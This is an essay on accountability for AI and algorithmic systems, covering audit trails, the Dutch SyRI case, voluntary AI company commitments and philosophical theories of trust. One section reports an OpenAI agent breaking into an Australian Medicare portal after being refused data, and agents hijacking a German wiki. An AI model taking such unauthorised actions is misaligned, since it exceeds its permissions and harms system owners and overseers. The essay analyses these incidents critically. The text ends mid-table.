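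Even an intact record may not show who is at fault. In another example from Künnemann and colleagues, a sender gives a number to a judge and to a messenger, who is supposed to pass it on to the judge. If the judge receives two different numbers, either the sender gave the messenger a different number or the messenger changed it. No verdict function can be right in both cases. The sender can solve this by signing the number, since the messenger can't forge a signature. The firm and the agency could similarly disagree about what the firm had disclosed about the model's errors, and signed documents would settle the dispute.

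Signatures are weaker evidence of whether people did their jobs properly. An official's signature proves that she approved a flag, but not that she read the file. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hospital whose doctors use AI to draft their notes and are supposed to check every draft. To find out whether the drafts contributed to delays in patients' care, the hospital needs to know how often doctors accepted them with few changes. The agency could likewise record how long officials spend on each flag, since an official who spends four seconds on one probably hasn't reviewed it.

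The third requirement is an agreed counterfactual, which is an account of what would have happened if some of the parties had behaved properly. Künnemann and colleagues accept that there is no consensus on how to choose one. Datta and colleagues explain that the analysis misses some causes if the counterfactual can differ too much from the log, and gives counterintuitive results if it must match the log too closely.

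*Algorithmic Accountability in Context. Socio-Technical Perspectives on Structural Causal Models* (2021) shows how much can depend on this choice by comparing three causal models of the fatal Uber crash in Arizona. In the first, the safety driver could directly change the car's path. In the second, her influence passed through the software. In the third, she had no influence, so she cannot be accountable. The mathematics cannot determine which model is right. Evidence about the car's controls could rule some models out, but people would still have to agree on what they expected of a safety driver.

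In the benefits case, the verdict depends on whether the firm's test would have caught the error. Nobody ran the test, so no log shows the result, but investigators could run it now if the firm kept a copy of that version of the model. They would still have to decide which test the firm should have run, and the firm has an interest in arguing for an easy one.

### What is left for a learned model?

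Machine learning makes it much harder to supply a written rule. Engineers use machine learning largely because they can't specify the rule themselves, as with recognising objects in photographs. Kroll and colleagues note that the source code of such a system shows how it learned but not what it learned. Kroll adds that a learned rule doesn't go through the checks that people would apply to a rule they had written.

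He gives the example of a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. These patients had done well in the training data because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care. If the hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, some of them might have died. A perfect log would have shown the model working as trained, and Kroll's protocol could have proved that the model applied the same rule to every patient.

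Technical accountability still has two uses here. An authority can commit to a trained model before using it and prove that each result came from that model. If the model keeps learning, the authority needs a new commitment after every change. People can also write rules for their own conduct, even if they can't write one for the model's. The firm's duty to test and the agency's duty to review don't depend on a complete definition of fraud, which is why people could use the formal definition to reach a verdict in the benefits case.

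So the definition can be used to identify who skipped a safeguard, but not to judge whether the pattern the model learned was acceptable. The firm cannot avoid the second question by saying that nobody can explain the model. Kroll and colleagues note that choosing a model nobody can interpret, when others are available, is itself a design decision.

### Is transparency enough?

In 2016 the researcher danah boyd told a meeting at the European Parliament that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope". Her remarks, published as Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, use the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw in software that protected hundreds of thousands of web servers. The code was public, experts worked with it regularly, and everyone agreed on what it should do, but nobody found the flaw for more than two years. She thinks publishing an algorithm is even less useful when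 its results depend on personal data, as with Facebook's News Feed, because publishing the data would violate users' privacy.

Heartbleed shows that publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a fault. It is weaker evidence against using records to trace a fault after someone has noticed the harm, since investigators then know what to look for. Kroll and colleagues still agree with much of boyd's argument. They say that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. They add that an official could rerun a system that makes random choices, such as a lottery, until the preferred person wins, without changing the published code. They also point out that when a system changes often, the published version may be out of date before anyone has studied it.

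Like Bovens, Kroll thinks that transparency can serve accountability but is not the same thing. He sees records as a way to help one party answer to another, so he would settle who must answer to whom, and for what, before deciding which records to keep. Answering to a tribunal may require showing it things that the public never sees. He writes that records that are "ignored, unseen, or simply not acted upon" do little for accountability. The workshop report similarly distinguishes technical accountability, which supplies evidence, from legal accountability, which the evidence makes possible.

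boyd and Kroll disagree more deeply about values. boyd argues that nobody can hold a system to a standard of fairness until people decide what fairness means, such as whether it requires equal opportunity or reducing inequality. Kroll replies that people who will never agree on a definition may still agree on a procedure for deciding particular cases. Courts often work this way. His reply is less convincing for a system that makes 100,000 decisions before the first appeal, because the agency must choose a standard for the model before then. An appeal can later correct the standard, but only for people whose cases are reviewed or still undecided.

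### Logging duties and audit trails

Lawmakers and standards bodies have adopted parts of the technical view. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Ojewale and colleagues say this would let regulators check whether the systems operated as intended. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding whether people receive public benefits, so the requirement would probably apply to the model in the benefits case. It was originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

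*From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a security control on accountability and traceability from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The control requires that people can trace an action "to the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". This is difficult with AI agents, which currently lack reliable ways to establish their identity. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, linked to information that others could look up before dealing with that instance. If a false message from another organisation's agent had stopped the claimant's payments, she could use such an identifier to find out which organisation to ask, but not whether it had been careless.

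Ojewale and colleagues found that the records an investigator needs are often missing or scattered. They imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank would need to know which version of the model was running that day, what instructions and settings it had, who approved it, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many organisations, this information is spread across engineering tools, configuration files and emails.

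Their solution is an audit trail, a dated record that reveals any tampering and covers a model from its training data to its daily use. Unlike an ordinary engineering log, it records people's decisions as well as technical events. If a manager waives a test, the trail contains the waiver, the reason and the manager's name. It should also cover handovers between organisations, since no single company controls the whole process. The researchers have released free software to show that this is feasible. If the tribunal could make the firm disclose such a trail, the benefits claimant could see that the test was skipped and who decided to skip it, instead of having to discover the omission herself.

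An audit trail cannot show whether the manager's reason was good enough. *From Traceability to Justifiability* makes this point about software written largely by AI agents. Standards define traceability partly as showing each element's reason for existing, but the record does not show whether that reason is sound.

Everyday practice also lags behind these proposals. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one practitioner called the lack of traceability a "significant issue" because staff were copying AI-generated content into their work without recording where it came from. If an official at the agency had pasted the claimant's file into a public chatbot and relied on its answer, the log of the agency's own model would not show it.

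## Is accountability a commitment to other people?

A company could keep a flawless audit trail and still refuse to explain itself to anyone it had harmed. Some writers conclude that accountability exists only between people, or between organisations that people run, and is not a property of systems.

Researchers hold both views, often without spelling them out. Donia (2022), in *Normative Logics of Algorithmic Accountability*, identifies five ideas of what accountability for algorithms is meant to achieve: verification, representation, social licence, fiduciary duty and legal compliance. The software of Künnemann and colleagues provides verification. The other four ideas involve other people, such as those an organisation represents or those whose interests it has a duty to protect.

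### Accountability as a social practice

In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, the ethicist Deborah Johnson (2022) thinks the debate has focused too much on how opaque algorithms are and too little on the people who make and use them. She gives a detailed version of the social view, describing accountability as a social practice with five elements.

| Element | What it involves | In the benefits case |
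|---|---|---|
| Actors | People or organisations that have to explain their conduct | The firm and the agency |
| Forums | Those who demand the explanation and judge it | The claimant, the tribunal, auditors, the press |
| Shared beliefs and norms | Expectations about who owes an explanation, for what, and what makes it adequate | An agency needs a good reason to stop someone's payments |
| Performance | Asking for, giving and judging an explanation | The tribunal's hearing |
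| Sanctions | Consequences for an actor whose explanation fails | An order to restore the payments, or bad publicity |

The practice of accountability is meant to limit power. Johnson regards designers and users as the central actors because designers have the power to make algorithms and users have the power to apply them. She excludes the algorithm itself because it can't have obligations, answer questions or face consequences.

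Accountability depends largely on norms. After a bridge collapses, investigators can ask whether the manufacturer made a beam to the right standard, whether the engineers calculated its size correctly, and whether someone allowed too much traffic. Each question relies on a norm that existed before the collapse. In 2022 Johnson found few comparable norms for choosing training data or deciding that a model was accurate enough to use.

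Giving an explanation can strengthen the norm of accountability even when the explanation is bad. When activists ask a company about pollution and it replies with a report on its charitable work, it avoids the question but reinforces the idea that outsiders are entitled to ask. This seems too optimistic as a general rule, since people may also get used to evasive reports and stop expecting better ones.

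Johnson builds on Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, but thinks it describes only well-established practices, in which both sides believe that the actor owes an explanation. When Volkswagen's emissions fraud came to light, customers, regulators and Volkswagen itself all agreed that the company owed an explanation. But if accountability required this shared belief, a president who saw no need to answer public calls for an explanation would not be accountable. Nobody could defy accountability, because refusing to recognise it would end it. She concludes that an actor who denies owing an explanation may still owe one.

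In her other, harder example, a citizens' group asks a factory which chemicals it releases into the local water supply, and the factory refuses to answer because no law requires it to. The law represents a broad public, so one forum supports the factory's refusal while another, the citizens' group, does not. Johnson treats such disagreements as a possible sign of a practice "in the making". Repeated demands may persuade people that the factory owes an answer, and legislators may eventually make answering a legal duty.

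Bovens could accept most of this. He defines accountability by the actor's obligation, not by the actor's belief in it, so the president's case is a problem for him only if obligations depend on beliefs. Johnson's more important contribution is to explain how people come to recognise new obligations. But a demand isn't enough to create an obligation. The factory owes its neighbours an answer because they drink the water, whereas a scientist owes nothing to conspiracy theorists who insist on an explanation of a plot that doesn't exist.

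### Where do the standards come from?

A forum also needs a standard for judging the answer, and Lechterman argues that accountability cannot provide one. Officials who faithfully carry out a genocidal regime's orders are highly accountable in many respects. Software engineers may be fully accountable to managers who want to maximise profit at any social cost. In both cases, the accountability procedures work but make things worse.

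People often disagree about which standard to apply to AI. Lechterman describes a credit-rating algorithm whose designers want to make loans more widely available. They succeed, and fewer borrowers default, but the algorithm treats certain people unfairly. Someone who judges it by intentions or results may approve, while someone who judges it by how it treats each applicant may not. A fuller explanation from the lender would not settle the disagreement, because both people may already agree on the facts. Publishing more standards doesn't necessarily help either, since companies can pick the ones that burden them least.

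Lechterman thinks accountability procedures are useful even before people agree on standards. Documents and impact assessments help people discover problems, and legislators can use them to write more detailed rules. Some standards are also beyond reasonable dispute, and people can condemn a violation of basic human rights without a complete theory of justice.

This is compatible with Johnson's claim that calling people to account can help to create norms, because a practice can produce a norm without showing that the norm is good. If enough claimants complain, the benefits agency may start writing to people before it stops their payments, and other agencies may copy it. But whether it is acceptable to flag 5% of honest claimants depends on how much weight honest people's losses should have against the cost of fraud, and the agency could answer every complaint promptly without getting closer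 to deciding that.

### The Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI

A Dutch case closely resembles the benefits case. From 2015 the national government and several municipalities used Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) to look for benefit and tax fraud by comparing data from many public bodies. The rules allowed 17 categories of data. A secret model calculated a score from suspicious indicators, and anyone whose score passed a threshold was a potential hit. After a human check, inspectors could file a risk report, which might stay in a register for two years. The law did not require them to tell the person concerned. The authorities used SyRI only in what they called problem districts.

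Official bodies had the first chance to demand an account of SyRI. The Dutch data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, criticised the plans as too broad, but parliament approved the legislation without a debate. A coalition of civil society groups later filed a freedom of information request, but the government withheld material that the coalition needed to judge whether SyRI was justified. The coalition sued in March 2018. A few months later, two members of parliament proposed making the system transparent, and a junior minister refused.

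The State told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. It refused to show the court the model or its indicators, saying that citizens could then adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The Hague District Court (2020) said it therefore could not check whether this description was correct.

On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, although it accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to link people's data. In its public summary of the judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the court called the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". Nobody could check whether the model linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background. It was also hard to see how people could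 defend themselves against a risk report if they could not find out what it was based on.

The remedy was narrower than the criticism. The Hague District Court declared that the SyRI rules did not bind the organisations that had won the case or the people whose interests they represented. It did not order the State to destroy the data or to disclose the risk model, and it said a separate administrative procedure was available for seeking disclosure. The government decided not to appeal.

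The claimants had therefore defeated the system without finding out how it worked. Like Johnson's president, the State denied that it owed an explanation, and the judges held its secrecy against it. But because the judges were reviewing the legislation rather than the model, their judgment did not establish whether the model discriminated, and it gave no explanation to anyone with a risk report against them. The most direct evidence about SyRI's performance came from local officials in the town of Capelle aan den IJssel, who reported that they had learned nothing from it that they didn't already know from other methods, and that they had pursued none of its leads.

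The State reasonably worried that revealing its model would help people cheat. Kroll's protocol could have let it prove, without revealing the model, that it applied one fixed model to everyone. That would not have satisfied the judges, who wanted to know whether the indicators were valid. But they objected to secrecy "without further legal safeguards to compensate", and they noted that no independent third party reviewed each project in advance. An inspector with full access to the model might have met their objection without helping anyone cheat.

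### Can a company bind itself?

The Dutch State was accountable because it was a party to the European Convention, but AI developers have chosen many of their safety obligations themselves. A promise to someone else gives that person a claim to have it kept, and the philosopher Katherine Hawley bases a theory of trust on commitments of this kind. But Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that someone bound only to himself is not bound, because he can release himself whenever he likes. So a company's commitment is binding only if someone outside the company can hold the company to it.

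In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting the models' weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft, and publicly reporting the models' limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in 2024.

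They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each company had met each one by the end of 2024. They used only information the companies had published themselves. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. The two agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
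| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The average score was about 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Half of the companies also scored zero for encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Companies did best on helping people identify AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%, but many earned these points automatically because they had no models that produced either.

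A company could score low without breaking its word, because only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. A high score is also inconclusive, because much of the wording was vague. Meta's partnerships with child-protection organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments.

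The study's strongest criticism is that nobody created a way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises to the White House. In Bovens's terms, the White House had actors and promises but had not set up a working forum. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that are precise, suited to each company's business and open to public verification, for example through a report six months later.

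A company can also withdraw a commitment openly. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It said it would publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

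Critics saw the change as evidence that Anthropic's promises were unreliable. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision.

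Anthropic may be right that one company's pause would achieve little. But competitors were already building more powerful models in 2023, and a commitment to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. The decision also illustrates Hobbes's point, because Anthropic could change the policy without permission from the employees, customers and legislators who may have relied on it. Its promise to publish risk reports still has some value, because critics can challenge a specific claim more easily than a general assurance. Anthropic could withdraw that promise too, except where the law requires it to publish.

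Companies can bind themselves more firmly. The Munich judges noted that Google had not given the publishers a binding promise with a penalty attached. The publishers could have enforced such a promise, and Google would have had to pay for breaking it. An AI developer could make a similar contract with an independent body, which could then decide whether changed circumstances justified releasing the developer.

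### What did OpenAI owe Australia?

On 19 June 2026, OpenAI was running an AI agent internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent was researching medical spending, and it tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The government said the agent had not accessed personal information.

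Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. (Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had originally dated the breach to 18 July.)

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing billions of agent runs |
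| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach by this date |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
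| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach |

OpenAI owed different things to different people, and it owed Services Australia a prompt warning because other intruders could have used the same vulnerability. It could not have warned anyone before it discovered the breach, although it might have to explain why discovery took up to eight weeks. But it had documented the breach by 12 August and waited another 29 days to send the email. It may have wanted to check the facts, but it could have sent a first warning without a complete investigation.

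Ministers needed an account of what the agent had done. In the email, OpenAI described how its model had got in, said it had found no evidence of access to personal information, and offered a briefing. However, it sent the email to an address that members of the public use to report security weaknesses, even though it was reporting its own intrusion into a government system. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that both the delay and the manner of notification were unacceptable, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said that until the briefing, officials had not been confident they knew what the agent had been doing.

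The public heard about the breach 97 days after it happened. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public, so the direct harm appears to have been small. But people can have a strong claim to an explanation even when they have little claim to compensation. Services Australia lost almost a month in which it could have secured the portal. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, also reported that three other government systems may have been compromised, which made early notice more important.

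The government that demanded an account from OpenAI also had to give one to parliament. Its staff had overlooked the email for a day and a half, the news had taken nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and its security agencies had failed to detect the breach. An inquiry was to examine the agencies' failure and whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The emails and messages became public because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for them.

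Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI had also failed to disclose an earlier incident, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki, and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. In September OpenAI announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation or evade oversight. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

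Publishing these cases helps outsiders spot patterns and other developers avoid the same mistakes. But Bovens would not count it as accountability by itself, because OpenAI is not answering to a particular forum. If disclosure is voluntary, the company also decides which cases to include and when to publish them. A legal deadline would remove some of that discretion. European data protection law generally gives organisations 72 hours to notify a regulator after becoming aware of a personal data breach. A similar rule for intrusions by AI agents would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach by 15 August at the latest.

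### Records without a forum, and a forum without records

Between 12 August and 10 September, OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach, but nobody in Australia knew enough to ask about it, so OpenAI alone decided whether the agency would get a warning. The record was still useful, because without it OpenAI would have struggled to find one intrusion among billions of runs, and Australia might never have learned of the breach. A company can also use such records to correct its agents without outside pressure.

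The judges in The Hague had the opposite problem, with the authority to demand a justification but no information about the model. They could still rule against the State because it had to justify its intrusion into people's lives and could not do so while keeping the model secret. If the claimants had needed to prove that the model discriminated, the secrecy would have protected the State. The European Union's new product liability rules treat uncooperative manufacturers in a similar way, by presuming that the product is defective.

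So a forum can make up for some missing records, and it may be able to order an actor to hand them over or keep better ones in future. Records can't replace a missing forum in the same way, which is a good reason to prefer the social view of what accountability is. But a forum can't recover records that nobody made, and ruling without them is crude. For example, the court in SyRI rejected the legal basis for every risk report, whether or not the report was accurate.

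The Ethereum network can confiscate a deposit without anyone asking for an explanation, but people chose that rule and those who put down deposits accepted it, so it is not a clear counterexample. The rule also leaves little room for excuses, since a participant whose backup computer signs a conflicting block by mistake can lose money in the same way as a cheat. That may be tolerable for people who volunteered to take part, but not for someone who depends on benefits to pay her rent.

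Suppose the claimant in the benefits case can appeal to a tribunal, but the firm and the agency kept no records. The tribunal could restore her payments because the agency cannot justify having stopped them. But it would struggle to find out whether the firm skipped its test or the official skipped the review, so the same mistake could easily happen again. If there were good records but no tribunal, the agency could find the mistake and correct it for future claimants, but still leave her in rent arrears.

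## Does answering for harm take goodwill, or only competence?

A claimant who wins her appeal may still wonder whether the firm was unable to build a fair model or didn't care whether honest people lost their income. Her loss is the same either way, but the answer affects how she should regard the firm and whether anyone should depend on it again. Philosophers who write about trust largely agree that a trustworthy person must be competent, with the skill and resources to do what others rely on them to do. They disagree about what else trustworthiness requires. The best-known answer is goodwill, which means giving weight to the interests of the people who depend on you, for their sake.

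### How trust differs from reliance

To rely on something is to act on a prediction that it will perform, without assuming anything about its motives. Immanuel Kant reportedly kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. Annette Baier observes in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that they might have been disappointed if he had slept in, but not betrayed. She thinks betrayal requires trust, and that trusting people means depending on their goodwill.

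People can rely on someone and trust him at the same time. Shoppers may rely on a grocer to guard against poisoned food because he wants to make a profit, and also trust that he doesn't want his customers harmed. If they stop trusting him, they can still rely on his interest in profit.

Baier's *Trust* (1991) discusses a John Updike story in which a father coaxes his three-year-old son, Harold, to jump into a swimming pool, then fails to catch him. The boy's mother slaps the father. Harold grows up trusting his father and distrusting his mother, although she is more dependable. Baier compares her to "a well-programmed robot" that will always attack whoever endangers her child. In Baier's view, trusting people means letting them decide how to look after something that matters to you, and being willing "to delay the accounting for a while".

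Trust therefore postpones accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* suggests that beyond some point, the more you monitor and constrain someone, the less you trust them. The claimant needs a tribunal partly because she cannot choose her benefits agency or see how it works, so she has to rely on it whether or not she has reason to trust it. Accountability is most useful to people in her position, which is an initial reason to doubt that it depends on the goodwill of whoever is being held accountable.

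### Goodwill, self-interest and commitment

Karen Jones added a condition to Baier's theory in 1996. Besides having goodwill and competence, the trusted person must be favourably moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. This explains why people sometimes resent being trusted. They may mind being counted on, though few mind being thought well of.

Critics object that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her, and that people trust strangers to behave decently without supposing that the strangers feel kindly towards them. *Demoralising Trust* (Bennett 2021) notes that kindness can even get in the way, giving the example of a doctor so anxious to spare a patient's feelings that she is reluctant to disclose a bad diagnosis. Defenders can widen "goodwill" to include honesty and conscientiousness, but Jones came to worry that this made it a "meaningless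 catchall".

Jones's later account, in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, drops the word "goodwill". On this account, a trustworthy person is competent and responds directly to the fact that someone is counting on them. Counting on something means building it into your plans, so that you end up worse off if it doesn't happen. The claimant counts on her payments because she needs them for her rent. A trustworthy official would treat her reliance as a reason to check the flag before stopping the payments.

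The political theorist Russell Hardin thought self-interest could take the place of goodwill. If you value our relationship, you have your own reason to take my interests seriously. In his words, quoted by InterPARES Trust, "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a sexist employer who wants to keep his female employees mainly so that he can fantasise about them. He treats them well enough to make them stay, which meets Hardin's condition, but they would be wrong to trust him.

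Hardin's theory does help explain what goes wrong in the benefits case. The firm wants the agency to renew its contract, so it has a reason to care about whatever the agency cares about. But the firm has no continuing relationship with the claimant, so if the agency cares mainly about catching fraud, the firm has no self-interested reason to protect her.

Katherine Hawley's theory bases trust on commitments rather than motives. Lewendon-Evans quotes her two definitions in a review of her book *How To Be Trustworthy*, which has the same title as the book. To trust someone to do something is to believe they have a commitment to doing it and to rely on them to meet that commitment. To distrust them is to believe they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. Commitments can come with a job, and they can be unspoken or unwelcome.

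Hawley thinks theories based on motives explain distrust poorly. She imagines an honourable person who campaigns openly to have her imprisoned for her crimes. This person bears her ill will and certainly won't help her, but is completely honest, so she has no reason to distrust them. In her chapter *Trustworthiness*, Hawley concludes that people can be trustworthy whatever their motives for keeping their commitments.

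Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, thinks this goes too far. Suppose a friend promises to meet you at the pub, forgets, and then promises someone else in your group to be there. The friend will keep the promise to you, but only by accident, so this isn't a sign of trustworthiness. Bennett therefore requires the commitment itself to motivate the person. This demands much less than goodwill, since someone can keep a promise out of duty without caring about the person they made it to.

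Research on organisations often avoids choosing among these theories by measuring several qualities at once. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) proposed that people judge others by three:

- **Ability** is skill in a particular area. An excellent analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer.
- **Benevolence** is wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, apart from any profit to yourself.
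- **Integrity** is keeping to principles that the other person finds acceptable. A firm that consistently pursues profit at all costs has principles, but few of the people it affects would accept them.

Competence, honesty and goodwill can each be present without the others. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee choosing a mentor. A competent and honest manager with no attachment to her might use what she admits about her mistakes to benefit the company at her expense. A kind manager who doesn't understand the company's politics might damage her career while trying to help.

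Hawley's theory is the closest of these to accountability, because a commitment already gives someone a claim to an explanation. The agency is committed to paying people who are entitled to benefits, so the claimant can complain that it broke this commitment without having to prove anything about its motives.

But accountability covers more than broken commitments. In another of Hawley's examples, two armed strangers meet in a lawless desert in the Wild West, and neither has promised to spare the other. If one shoots and kills the other, Hawley thinks this shows many vices, but not untrustworthiness. The killer is still accountable for the murder. Similarly, the firm might owe the claimant an answer even if its only commitments were to the agency, because it owes ordinary care to people its product can hurt.

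### Taking on more than one can do

If trustworthiness means avoiding unfulfilled commitments, then it matters which commitments a person takes on. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes "the terribly nice person who can't say 'no' to a request" and so misses deadlines or does slapdash work. Another overestimates his skill. Neither person lies or wishes anyone harm, but both are untrustworthy. Hawley (2019), in *How to be trustworthy*, holds that making a commitment is subject to norms of competence as well as sincerity. So a person who promises something they cannot do has gone wrong before the promise falls due.

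People can avoid this failing by promising almost nothing, but Hawley considers such caution a vice too. It can also be impossible, because friendship and work bring what she calls meta-commitments, which are commitments to take on further commitments later. A public agency is an extreme case, since the law requires it to pay benefits whether or not it has enough trained staff. A software firm can usually turn down a contract. On Hawley's view, the firm is therefore more open to criticism than the agency, although the agency did choose to buy the model.

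Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, objects that Hawley's definition of trust leaves out competence. In his example, Elizabeth orders food for an important work dinner from a company she believes in. Then a friend tells her that the company is sincere and well-meaning but has a terrible record of late deliveries. She has no time to arrange anything else, so she keeps the order and hopes for the best. She still believes that the company has a commitment to deliver on time, and she still relies on it to do so. Hawley's definition therefore implies that she trusts the company, when plainly she no longer does.

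Tallant proposes that you trust someone to do something if you believe that they ought to do it and that they would do it if called upon. Elizabeth believes the first but not the second. His "ought" can be moral, as with a promise, or predictive, as when someone says that a ladder ought to hold. His account therefore covers both trust in people and the looser sense in which people trust a ladder. Only the moral kind gives anyone grounds to complain or demand an explanation.

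Tallant's objection succeeds against Hawley's definition of trust, but not against her account of trustworthiness. On that account, the food company is untrustworthy because it takes orders it can't deliver, which is what Elizabeth has learned from her friend. Tallant's own definition of distrust requires uncertainty, which oddly implies that nobody can distrust a person they are sure will lie.

Hawley's view implies that incompetence can increase blame for a harm as well as reduce it. A passer-by who gives clumsy first aid after a car crash has an excuse, because the victim needed help and nobody better was available. A surgeon who botches an operation she never trained for has no excuse, because she invited the patient to rely on a skill she lacked and could have referred him to a colleague.

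Baier discusses a harder case, in which a psychotherapist tells a patient to fall backwards into another patient's arms. The second patient says "Trust me!", as instructed, but isn't strong enough to catch the first. Baier applies several principles from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. One requires people to take due care not to raise reasonable but false expectations when others could lose a lot by acting on them. Another requires people who have deliberately or carelessly raised such expectations to prevent the resulting loss. If the second patient rightly feared he was too weak, he broke both principles, although he had no wish to manipulate anyone. The therapist broke them too.

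The firm would break the first principle if it told the agency that its model was 95% accurate and let the agency assume that most flags would be right. Once the firm discovered the misunderstanding, the second principle would also require it to warn the agency, even at the risk of losing the contract. The official with a few minutes for each flag is more like the passer-by, because she had little choice about taking on the work.

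Incompetence excuses people who could not have known their limits or had no reasonable way to refuse the task, but it counts against people who invited others to rely on them and ignored signs that they weren't up to the job.

### Separating competence from alignment in AI

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, apply a similar division to AI assistants, which plan and carry out tasks for their users. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, they ask when users' trust in an assistant is justified, and they assess competence and alignment separately for both the assistant and its developer. They use "alignment" to mean benevolence and integrity together.

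| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Can do what it is supposed to do | Fits the user's values and interests |
| Developer | Can build an assistant with those capabilities | Has the competence, motives and commitments to build an assistant that fits the user's values and interests |

A badly aligned assistant does not always come from a badly motivated developer. Manzini and colleagues describe a medical assistant trained on posts from an online forum where people without medical training discuss their health. Its advice may sound convincing but be dangerous. If the developer wanted to help patients and chose poor data, its failing was one of competence. In another example, a travel assistant favours airlines and hotels that have paid for special access to its users. This assistant does what its developer designed it to do, so the problem is the developer's motives. (Whether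 an assistant could itself have motives is a separate question.)

Users can rarely observe any of this, so Manzini and colleagues ask for evidence at three levels. The first is the assistant's design, including alignment research, tests throughout development and studies of how people use the product. The second is the developer's organisational practices. Manzini and colleagues consider this second level necessary because large models can have unexpected capabilities and nobody can imagine every use of an assistant before its release. The third is governance by outside bodies that can check the developer on the public's behalf.

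Such evidence can indicate that an assistant is trustworthy but can't prove it. It also reduces the need for trust. Manzini and colleagues draw on a distinction between trust and confidence. For example, a hospital patient who knows nothing about the staff's motives can still be confident of good care because of professional standards, qualifications and laws. Manzini and colleagues also cite the view that people should prefer such assurances when the other side may have competing interests, as a company often does.

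This approach is weak for the benefits case because it focuses on users, and the fraud model's user is the agency. The firm could build a model that matches the agency's values perfectly and still be careless about the claimant, who never chose the model and may not know it exists. Assessing the firm's goodwill would therefore require looking at how it treats people outside the contract. Relevant evidence would include testing the model on honest claims and being willing to tell an agency that it was a bad idea to stop payments solely because the model had flagged a claim.

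### Four developers

Suppose that the agency follows the firm's advice in every respect and the claimant loses the same payments in each of four cases.

| Developer | How the harm came about | What it should say to her | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and caring | It tested the model thoroughly and recommended careful reviews, but the model later learned a false pattern that nobody could have expected | What happened, what care it took, and that it regrets her loss | None |
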